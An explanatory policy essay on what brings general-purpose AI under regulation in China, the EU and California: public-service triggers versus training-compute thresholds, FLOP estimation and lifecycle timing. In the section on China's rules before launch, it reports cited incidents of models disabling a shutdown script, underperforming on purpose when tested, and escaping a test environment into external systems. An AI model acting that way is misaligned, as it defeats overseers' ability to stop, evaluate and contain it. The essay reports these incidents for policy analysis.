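# Public launch or training compute: what brings an AI system under regulation in China, the European Union and the United States

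## What a regulatory trigger is and when in a model's life it acts

Each law on artificial intelligence has a trigger, the fact that brings an AI system, or the company behind it, under its rules. For general-purpose AI (models like those behind ChatGPT, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject), the main laws in China, the European Union and the United States use two different triggers. One is that a company has launched a service, and the other is that it has used a great deal of computation to train a model.

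China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply when a provider offers a generative AI service to the public. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and imposes duties on the company that places the model on the European market. In the United States, the former federal reporting rules and California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations.

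A public-service trigger acts when someone offers an AI service to the public, and a compute threshold acts when training uses more than a stated number of operations. A company that trains an enormous model but keeps it in-house never sets off a public-service trigger, while a start-up can offer a chatbot to millions of people using a model far too small for any compute threshold. Neither public release nor heavy use of training compute is the same as danger, so it matters which dangerous systems each kind of trigger misses.

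### Trigger and duty

A trigger determines whether a law applies. The duty is what must then be done, and who must do it is a separate choice. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, cites US banks with assets of $250 billion or more, which face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. The trigger is the size of the bank's assets, the duty is to submit to the extra scrutiny, and the bank bears that duty.

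In AI law, a trigger and the duties that follow from it can concern different things and apply at different times. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish a statute's "regulatory trigger" from its substance and point out that a trigger based on a model can carry duties that cover a whole company. One model trained with more than 10^26 operations could bring the developer's internal governance under the law, including its precautions against sabotage by its own staff. California's SB 53 covers developers from the start of training, but requires them to publish a transparency report on a new model only when they deploy it.

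The distinction also affects how much a bad trigger matters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less final the duty attached to it should be. It defends compute thresholds on that basis as an initial filter. Regulators use the threshold to choose which models to examine, then test those models to decide what safeguards they need. A company that has to notify the government about a harmless model loses little. If the same threshold required a licence, the same mistake could delay the company by months.

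### Missing the dangerous, catching the harmless

Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) calls a legal definition under-inclusive when it leaves out cases it should include, and over-inclusive when it includes cases that need no regulation given the law's objective. A threshold based only on training compute would be over-inclusive if it covered a huge weather-forecasting model, and under-inclusive if it missed a much smaller model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

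Whether a trigger has made an error depends on the objective it is judged against. If a government only wants to control what chatbots tell the public, a public-service trigger makes no error when it misses a model that never leaves the laboratory, since nobody outside can read its output. If the objective is to catch models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or that could escape their developer's control, missing the laboratory model is a serious omission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, includes those harms among the emerging risks of general-purpose AI. The comparison of the two kinds of trigger uses them to define "dangerous", although this standard is harsh on laws drafted for other purposes.

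Raising or lowering a threshold reduces one error but increases the other. A low compute threshold may be over-inclusive and a high one under-inclusive, as Heim and Koessler note, and nobody knows with much confidence how much computation it takes before a model becomes dangerous. To reduce both errors, a lawmaker has to change what the law measures or add a second condition. The volume of complaints is a poor guide to which error is more common, because companies that are regulated needlessly will complain, while a dangerous system that the law misses attracts no attention until something goes wrong.

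Lawmakers accept crude triggers because triggers must be practical to apply. One of Schuett's requirements for a legal definition is that people can easily tell, from information they normally have, whether a case falls under it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, similarly argues that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and easier for companies to predict. However, it gives the computation used in the first stage of training as its example of a proxy that can go wrong.

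### Counting the operations in training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the computer does a long series of multiplications and additions for each token. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares the number of FLOPs to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

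Training compute is the total number of such steps over the whole of training. It is easy to confuse with speed because engineers rate chips in FLOP per second. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, describe the 10^26 figure in an earlier Californian bill as operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the conversion for one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at 312 trillion a second.

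Nobody needs to count the steps one by one. For a standard language model the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes two, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this backward pass takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. *Do VSR Models Generalize Beyond LRS3?* (2023), a paper on lip-reading models, gives the same breakdown. The estimate leaves out some work, such as the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text a model takes in at once, but this is minor for large models. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compared the estimate with a component-by-component count and found little difference.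 The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer the formula to companies that need to know whether they are above or below a threshold.

Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This example model lies above the EU line of 10^25 and below California's 10^26. By the same formula, *UberWeb* (2026) puts Qwen3-8B, a real model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, at 1.7 × 10^24. *Apertus* (2025), which introduces an open model with 70 billion parameters, reports a more detailed count of 6.74 × 10^24 for the model's pre-training, about two-thirds of the EU line.

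Fairly ordinary design choices can move a model across a compute threshold. If the example model's developer had stopped at 8 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. To pass California's threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would need more than 83 trillion tokens. Architecture can matter as much. The example model is dense, so every parameter takes part in processing every token. In a mixture-of-experts model only some of them do, and *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that the estimate stays accurate for such models if one counts only the active parameters. A mixture-of-experts model with the same 200 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, would come to 2.4 × 10^24 on the example model's data, well below the EU threshold even though its advertised size would be the same.

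The European Commission also describes how to calculate the same number from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. The example model would take about four weeks to train on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and running at half that speed.

### The example model from plan to modification

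Before training, the developer chooses the number of parameters, gathers and cleans the training data, and reserves the chips. The developer can already calculate the figure of 2.4 × 10^25 at this point, because the plan contains the two numbers needed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the term "determination time" for the moment when someone can first know a quantity. For training compute that moment comes early, since developers estimate it for their own budgets. Test results are known only after development, and the number of users later still. A compute threshold can therefore act at the planning stage, which suits duties the developer has to prepare for before training begins, such as guarding an unfinished model against theft.

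The next stage is pre-training, the first and largest training run, in which the model learns from a broad range of data. It lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The example model's training compute passes 10^25 operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens, on the twelfth day of a four-week schedule. A compute threshold based on the actual count would act then. A public-service trigger is still far from acting, because there is no service yet.

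Pre-training produces a base model, which developers then refine in post-training. They fine-tune it on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than the standard estimate allows, because the model must also generate the answers it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate them, another through a reference model, and the usual six operations for learning, or about ten operations per parameter per token in total. At that rate, reinforcement learning on 1 trillion tokens would add 2 × 10^24 operations to the example model's total, an increase of about 8 per cent. The example model is already over the EU threshold, but a model of the same size that finished pre-training at 9 × 10^24 operations would cross it during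 this post-training, if post-training compute counts under the law.

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for leaving fine-tuning out of the count, because it usually added only around 1 per cent to the pre-training total and recounting after every round would be impractical. The first argument is now weaker. A year later Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20 per cent of the whole budget, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The practical objection still applies, since many companies may fine-tune the same model many times.

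Safety testing overlaps with post-training because developers alternate between the two. Testers try to get the model to do things like write malware or give useful help with a pathogen. The results are more direct evidence of how dangerous the model is than anything available earlier, but neither kind of trigger depends on them. A model that fails every test still falls below a compute threshold if its training used little enough compute, and it doesn't meet a public-service trigger until its developer releases it to the public.

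Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, for instance to write software or run experiments. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company paused access. A public-service trigger does not apply to internal use. A compute threshold has already taken effect by then if training used enough compute, though the EU's rule also involves placing the model on the market, which has not happened yet.

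A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the parameters on its own computers and provide access through an app or a programming interface, or it can publish them as open weights for anyone to download and run. A public-service trigger first acts when the app opens to the public, and it covers the whole system, whatever the size of the models inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the example of ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A compute threshold applies to one model at a time, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are any safer than one large model just because each took less computation to train. Open weights are harder to classify because the developer publishes a file and need not run any service, though someone who downloads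 the example model and uses it to offer a public chatbot does run one.

After release, other people change the model. Fine-tuning the example model on 10 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, one two-thousandth of the original training. A compute threshold then leads to opposite results depending on whether the law counts only the modifier's own computation or the total behind the modified model, which is still above 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Neither result depends on whether the change made the model more dangerous. A public-service trigger applies to the modifier only once the modified model is offered to the public.

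## China's trigger: offering a generative AI service to the public

Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply to the use of generative AI technology to provide the public in mainland China with services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content. The article exempts companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that research, develop or use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public", according to the unofficial English translation in AGORA, an online database of AI laws (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). Neither provision mentions a model's size, training compute or capabilities.

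### Article 2 clause by clause

The Measures cover only generative AI technology, which Article 22 defines as models and related technologies that can generate content such as text, images, audio or video. Spam filters and credit-scoring models only classify or score things, so the Measures don't cover them, however many people they affect. The list of content types is open-ended, so computer code surely counts, and a biological model that generates protein sequences probably does too, if someone offers it to the public.

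The Measures apply to services rather than models, so a company can fall under them without having trained a model. Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services. Two people who run a chat service on a model rented from another company meet this definition. It also expressly includes services offered through a programming interface, which lets one company's software send requests to another company's model and receive the answers.

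The territorial reach of the Measures depends on where the users are. They cover a Californian company that serves the public in Shanghai but not a Beijing company that serves only customers abroad, at least on the wording of Article 2.

The exemption covers using the technology as well as researching and developing it. Its list of exempt bodies ends in "etc.", so the kind of organisation hardly matters as long as it has not provided a generative AI service to the mainland public. The Measures set no limit on how capable the exempt model may be or how many employees may use it, and they do not require a company relying on the exemption to tell anyone.

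The exemption is less clear for a company that already runs a public chatbot and is training its successor. Read literally, the exemption no longer covers anything the company does, because it has provided services to the public. The more natural reading is that each activity is considered separately, so the unreleased successor remains exempt. But Article 7 requires "providers" to use lawful data and lawful base models in pre-training, and to take measures to improve data quality. A company with a public chatbot is already a provider, so these duties arguably apply to its next model from the first day of training.

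For a newcomer, the same duties take effect at launch but also cover the training that came before it. Nobody supervises the training under the Measures while it is under way, but once the service is public, Article 19 lets regulators require the developer to explain where the training data came from and how workers labelled it. A sensible developer therefore keeps those records from the start. This weakens the exemption for data, but it doesn't require anyone to test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities or protect it from theft.

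### How research and internal use came to be exempt

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the Measures on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The draft had no exemption for research or internal use, so a laboratory with an unfinished model, or a company whose staff used a chatbot to draft emails, could not be sure that it would fall outside the rules. The CAC and six other government bodies published the final text on 13 July.

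In *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, trace the exemption to the public comments. They say it spared developers a good deal of compliance work while building models. They add that it resolved a concern among many ordinary businesses that merely giving their staff generative AI tools would bring them under the rules.

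Industry also won concessions elsewhere in the text. The CAC and its partners dropped a draft requirement that generated content be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. They also dropped a rule giving providers three months to retrain a model to prevent it from producing the same illegal content again. The Library of Congress' *China*, which compares the two versions, lists further deletions, including a duty to make users register their real identities and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, then about $13,900.

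The changes also had a larger economic motive. Duan and colleagues place them in the context of American restrictions on advanced chips, which made it harder for Chinese companies to obtain computing power. They also point out that the final text cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as one of its foundations. The co-signing bodies included the economic planning agency and the ministries for science and for industry, whose job is largely to promote technology. The legal scholar Wang Liming argued at the time that the greatest danger for China was falling behind.

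All these reasons concern cost and growth. Chinese regulators were writing rules for chatbots in a hurry, and the objections they heard were about burdens on business. The exemption is therefore not evidence that they examined the risk of unreleased models and dismissed it.

### The public-opinion test

Every provider of a covered service has general duties on matters like illegal content, complaints and users' data. Under a second trigger in Article 17, only providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The April draft required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering its service to the public. The final article is narrower and leaves the details to existing regulations.

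The Measures do not define the phrase. It comes from a 2018 regulation on security assessments for internet services, which lists services such as forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, short video and live streaming, plus any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can move people to take part in a particular activity. A general chatbot resembles a forum only loosely, since each user talks to it alone. But millions of people may receive similar answers to the same political question, and a regulator could reasonably treat that as influence over public opinion. A tool that removes the background from product photographs is much harder to place in this category.

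*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview of Chinese AI regulation, explains that the same test decides who must file under two older sets of rules. One has covered recommendation algorithms since March 2022, and the other has covered "deep synthesis", meaning generated or altered media, since January 2023. So the regulators applied a test designed for online media to generative AI. The deep synthesis rules also require filing from "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service.

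The most recent official count comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing. Another 955 applications that directly call a model already on file had completed a separate registration with local offices. At the end of 2025 the figures were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In ten months national filings grew by two-thirds and local registrations more than doubled, with much of the growth in products built on other companies' models.

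These counts cover only services that went through the procedure, and the number that should have done so may be much larger. In July 2026 the CAC published the results of the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI applications. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, over six times the number on the two registers together. These products had not necessarily failed to file, since a product can break the rules in many other ways, but the total shows that the authorities pursue small products as well as the well-known chatbots.

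### Who counts as the public

The trigger depends on the word "public", which the Measures do not define. They set no minimum number of users and make no exception for paid access. A company has to judge borderline cases from the exemption, the definitions in Article 22 and the Measures' evident purpose of controlling content that reaches many people.

A tool for a firm's own staff is clearly exempt, because the exemption was written for such tools. A bank can give a chatbot to all 300,000 of its employees and stay outside the Measures, while a start-up that offers one to 3,000 customers is covered. If the bank puts the same chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions, it becomes a provider that day, even though the model and its capabilities are unchanged.

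A paid interface for businesses is harder to classify. Article 22 mentions programming interfaces, so a company can't avoid regulation just by selling access to software developers instead of running an app. The article also defines users to include organisations, so a business customer can count as one. But Article 2 requires a service to the public. An interface that any company can sign up for online looks public on any ordinary reading, unlike a contract to supply one steelmaker with a model that drafts its maintenance manuals. The exemption protects this sort of industrial use, among others.

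A supplier that sells model access to one customer, which then runs a public chatbot, falls between those two cases. The customer is plainly a provider. The text does not make clear whether the supplier is one too, but the supplier has a strong reason to act as if it were because of how the registers work. According to the CAC's notice, local registration is for applications that call a model already on file, so the customer cannot use that route if the supplier has not filed. The notice also instructs providers of launched applications to display the name of the model they use and its filing or launch number, so an unfiled model would be easy to notice. The supplier may also have to file as a technical supporter under the deep synthesis rules, whether or not it is a provider.

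The Measures don't specify when an invitation-only trial becomes a public service. A company that lets 50 outside testers try a model under a confidentiality agreement is still developing it in any normal sense, and the model's answers reach only those testers, but one that hands out half a million invitation codes on social media is in effect offering the model to the public. On this point the Measures don't meet Schuett's requirement that people can easily tell whether a law covers them. A cautious company will file before it widens a trial, since Article 21 allows regulators to suspend a service in serious cases. The uncertainty matters more for dangerous models than for chatbots in general, because a developer could give a very capable model to a few chosen customers and argue, with some justification, that it had not offered anything to the public.

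Under Article 20, if a foreign service that people in China can reach does not comply with Chinese law, the CAC notifies other agencies, which take "technical measures and other necessary measures". Duan and colleagues expect this to mean blocking the website or app, and they think the article is aimed mainly at non-compliant services offered to the Chinese public. The article is less clear about a foreign company that bars Chinese users when some of them get around the restriction. The company has hardly "provided" them with a service, but the authorities could presumably still block it.

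A Chinese company that builds a foreign model into its own product is the provider, so it has to comply with the Measures and regulators can punish it directly. China's main option against the foreign developer under the Measures is to block access to the Chinese market. This protects the Chinese public from unwanted content fairly well, but it doesn't stop someone abroad from using a model to attack Chinese computer networks, because the attacker doesn't need access to the Chinese market.

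### What the trigger catches

The purpose of the trigger is clear from the duties it brings. Article 9 makes a provider responsible as a producer of online information content, much as if it had written the answers itself. Article 4 forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is false and harmful. When a provider finds illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. These harms depend on an audience, so public launch is a good point for the law to start applying.

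Chinese regulators' priorities have not changed much since 2023. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after China's main annual AI conference, finds that they still focus much more on information security and political content than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control over AI systems.

A public-service trigger covers many systems that a compute threshold misses. Suppose a phone maker trains a model with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, on 10 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate this takes 1.8 × 10^23 operations, less than 2 per cent of the EU's threshold, yet the maker might install the model on 50 million phones. In China the maker would have to file if the service meets the public-opinion test. Phone makers file such services. The CAC announced seven in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree, and another three in September and October.

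The 955 locally registered applications are a still clearer example. Their makers may have done no training, in which case their own training compute is zero and no compute threshold would cover them. The applications can still do harm through how they present a model and to whom. A companion app that encourages a lonely teenager to treat it as a romantic partner may run on an ordinary model. China issued separate rules for such services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the rules apply only to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and ban virtual partners for minors. They are also triggered by offering a service to the public, but they depend on the type of service instead of the public-opinion test.

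A public launch is also easy to check, since an official can find a chatbot in an app store without the company's help. The developer has its own records of training compute, but outsiders can only estimate it from what the developer publishes or what is known about its chips.

China's trigger looks much worse when judged by how well it identifies systems that could cause severe harm. Most of the 1,245 filed services probably pose no such threat, and a far more capable model used only internally need not appear on either register.

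### Chinese rules that apply before launch

The exemption in Article 2 covers only the Interim Measures. 解 and colleagues describe AI regulation as based on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. A laboratory that trains a model on people's medical records still has to obey the law on personal information, even if it never releases the model. But these laws protect data and networks, and a developer can train a model with dangerous abilities on lawful data.

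China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, includes a clause that commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Although the law is binding, the clause adds no new legal requirements, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, so it gives developers of unreleased models no new duties.

The ethics review rules go much further. They are binding, and they apply to research projects regardless of whether a system is launched or how much computation it uses. On 2 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions issued the final AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Service Measures, which require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions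 permit", but the final version dropped that qualification. AI Safety in China reports that certain high-risk projects need a further round of expert review.

It is unclear how much this review would do about a dangerous model. The institution running the project either uses its own committee or pays an outside service centre to do the review. Two government-linked institutes have so far only announced plans for standards on how reviewers should assess risk. The committee also reviews a project before it proceeds, so it has no test results to go on. It could well approve a plan for a larger language model without learning how good the model would be at breaking into computers. The review will more reliably catch projects with objectionable purposes than projects that turn out badly.

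China's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses dangerous abilities more directly, but it isn't binding. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, includes a way to roll a model back to an earlier version during research and development, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) welcomed the framework's acknowledgement that people could misuse open-source models, but found the proposed countermeasure, a general call for stronger assessment, unsatisfying.

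TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, replaced it with a third version in September 2026. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes guidelines for model research and development. It also cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment and intruded into real external systems. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, at a speed and in a direction that people may fail to foresee or control.

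Several of these incidents took place in tests, so the harm can begin without a public launch. The committee wrote the framework under the guidance of the CAC, which also led the drafting of the Interim Measures, so the regulator now knows about a class of risk that its main AI rules leave out. The framework suggests grading risks by a system's level of intelligence and the setting and scale of its use. Regulators could apply the intelligence criterion, unlike the public-opinion test, to an unreleased model.

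Guidance of this kind can still have some force. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of law interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), compares the framework to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company, even though it is not compulsory. A company that already deals with the regulator and has a public service to protect has more reason to follow it than a laboratory with nothing on the market. The national standard for generative AI, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in effect since 1 November 2025, doesn't bind such a laboratory either. It sets basic safety requirements for services and is recommended, not mandatory, as the "GB/T" in its number indicates.

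At a meeting on 29 June 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for better systems of ethics review, testing and certification for AI. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) concludes that Beijing is preparing to require models to pass safety checks before release. The meeting's statement is a political signal and doesn't bind companies. Even if the prediction is right, a check on release would come after the developer had begun using the model internally, unless the rules also required earlier tests.

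Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November that China still had no unified national AI law and that the government intended to speed up work on one.

Three groups of legal scholars have published their own proposals, which have no legal force. The newest, by scholars at Nanjing University in April 2026, is 13 pages long and leaves most of the detail to later regulations. According to AI Safety in China's summary, the draft gives developers separate obligations from those of providers and users, so a law based on it could apply to a company before it launches anything. The draft defines high-risk activities partly by field, such as healthcare or critical infrastructure, and partly by capabilities that could cause systemic risk. Those capabilities include automated decision-making, large-scale dissemination and social mobilisation. Two articles in state media that month argued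 that conditions were not ripe for a law and that a systematic statute would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

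## The EU's trigger: 10^25 FLOP and placing a model on the market

The EU's AI Act regulates models as well as the services built on them, so a developer can come under it without running a chatbot. A company has duties for a general-purpose model only if it places the model on the EU market, and training compute largely determines how demanding those duties are.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Mätzler reports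 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026.

### The 10^23 line for general-purpose models

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. A small developer can't easily check that, so the European Commission added a compute threshold in its guidelines of July 2025. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission based the threshold on a sample of eight models with roughly a billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It dropped several smaller models from universities and non-profits that were in an earlier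 sample, because it considered them unrepresentative of the models that the Act should cover.

The number is only indicative, and a model's actual abilities can override it in either direction. For example, the guidelines describe a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations. It exceeds the number and outputs text, but it isn't general-purpose because it only does transcription well. A weather model trained with the same compute isn't general-purpose either. Excluding such models avoids one obvious kind of over-inclusion, but it also leaves highly specialised models outside the systemic-risk rules altogether. A model that can only design proteins would be exempt however much compute was used to train it, because it isn't general-purpose.

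The lower threshold covers many more models than the higher one. The phone maker's 3-billion-parameter model, trained with 1.8 × 10^23 operations, would probably count as general-purpose and bring the lighter duties. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 by July 2025 and another 126 that might be above it, according to the technology news site The Stack.

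### What makes a model a systemic-risk model

According to the *Article 51* page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, a general-purpose model belongs in the higher class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Another article defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total, unless its provider shows otherwise.

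So the legal test is capability, and compute is a proxy for it. The Act also allows for benchmarks and other technical tools, but the Commission must first specify them in delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation. Until it does, under the Commission's guidelines, a provider must notify only if its model passes 10^25 FLOP or is a sufficiently large modification of a model already classed as systemic-risk. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations could match the best in the world and, on the wording of Article 51, already be a systemic-risk model, but its provider would have no duty to notify anyone.

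### Which operations count

A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, states that the total includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before deployment. The guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 answers counts. Post-training counts too, so a model that finishes pre-training at 9 × 10^24 operations can still cross the threshold during reinforcement learning.

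Providers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and research that only adds to the staff's knowledge. They may also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning, and of "parent" models used in distillation, where a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose the developer of the example model uses it to generate 5 trillion tokens and trains a model with 20 billion parameters on them. Training the small model takes 6 × 10^23 operations. Generating the text takes another 2 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter per token, and these operations count as long as the text isn't publicly accessible. The 2.4 × 10^25 operations used to train the large model don't count, so the total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the threshold.

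The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 per cent, in the provider's best judgement. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that took just over 10^25 to train.

### Notifying before training and contesting the result

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that it will. Because providers allocate chips in advance, the Commission's guidelines expect them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins and to notify if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is below that, they should keep monitoring the total during and after training.

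The developer of the example model would therefore have to notify at the planning stage, well before cumulative compute passes 10^25 FLOP on the twelfth day of training. It would report 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2.6 × 10^25 if it already planned reinforcement learning on 1 trillion tokens, and explain how it arrived at the number.

The provider can argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof and should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. It can't rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

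The provider's most promising argument is that its model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission expects the bar for high-impact capabilities to rise as models improve. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. If the example model performed like GPT-4, its provider would have a good case today but wouldn't have had one in 2023. A rising bar stops the class from filling up with old models, but it fits poorly with a concern about absolute dangers, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains just as useful for that after better models appear.

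### Designation below the line

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model that is below 10^25. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The criteria are in Annex XIII, and a recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's guide to the Act, gives examples:

- the quality or size of the training data
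- the number of business and end users
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its autonomy and scalability
- the tools it has access to.

The criteria cover both capability and reach. A moderately capable model with a very large number of users could qualify partly because of its popularity, which no compute threshold measures. A small model could qualify because of its capability if it worked unusually well on its own with powerful tools. In principle, the criteria let the EU include models that the 10^25 FLOP threshold wrongly leaves out.

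The Commission can designate a model below the line only if it finds out about the model, and the provider has no duty to notify it. Designation also takes effect only when the Commission informs the provider, whereas a model above the threshold is in the class from the moment it passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, according to its *Article 52* page. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published one or publicly designated any model below the line. The Scientific Panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August, so it has had little time to send alerts.

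### The one-third rule for modified models

Thousands of companies fine-tune models that others have trained, and the Act doesn't specify when one of them becomes a provider itself. The European Commission treats such a company as a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is presumed to be one too, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission.

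For the example model, a third of the original training compute is 8 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens takes far less than that. A modifier would need about 6.7 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold, more than many developers use to train a model from scratch.

A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With the example model, this modifier becomes a provider at 2.8 trillion tokens, much sooner than one who knows or can estimate the original compute.

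The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. It assumes that a large change in a model takes a lot of compute. The underlying test of significant change would still cover a modification that used little compute but removed a model's safeguards, but a company that relied on the one-third figure would conclude that it had no duties. The original developer can't use the rule to have a further-trained model treated as a new one, because the Commission treats all of that developer's further training as part of the same model.

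### Placing a model on the Union market

The Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", wherever they are established. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The guidelines list the usual ways of doing this, including through a programming interface, a download, a chatbot or a mobile app.

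They also list copying a model onto a customer's own computers. The Act doesn't require a release to the public, so supplying a single customer can be enough. It is unclear whether China's Interim Measures cover a developer that gives a very capable model to a few chosen companies, but the Act clearly does if those companies are in the Union.

A developer outside the EU can also become a provider through someone else's product. If an American company supplies a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into an app and launches the app in France, the Commission treats the model as being on the EU market and the American company as its provider. The American company can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use in the EU. If the Canadian company still launches the app in France, it becomes the model's provider.

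### Research and internal use

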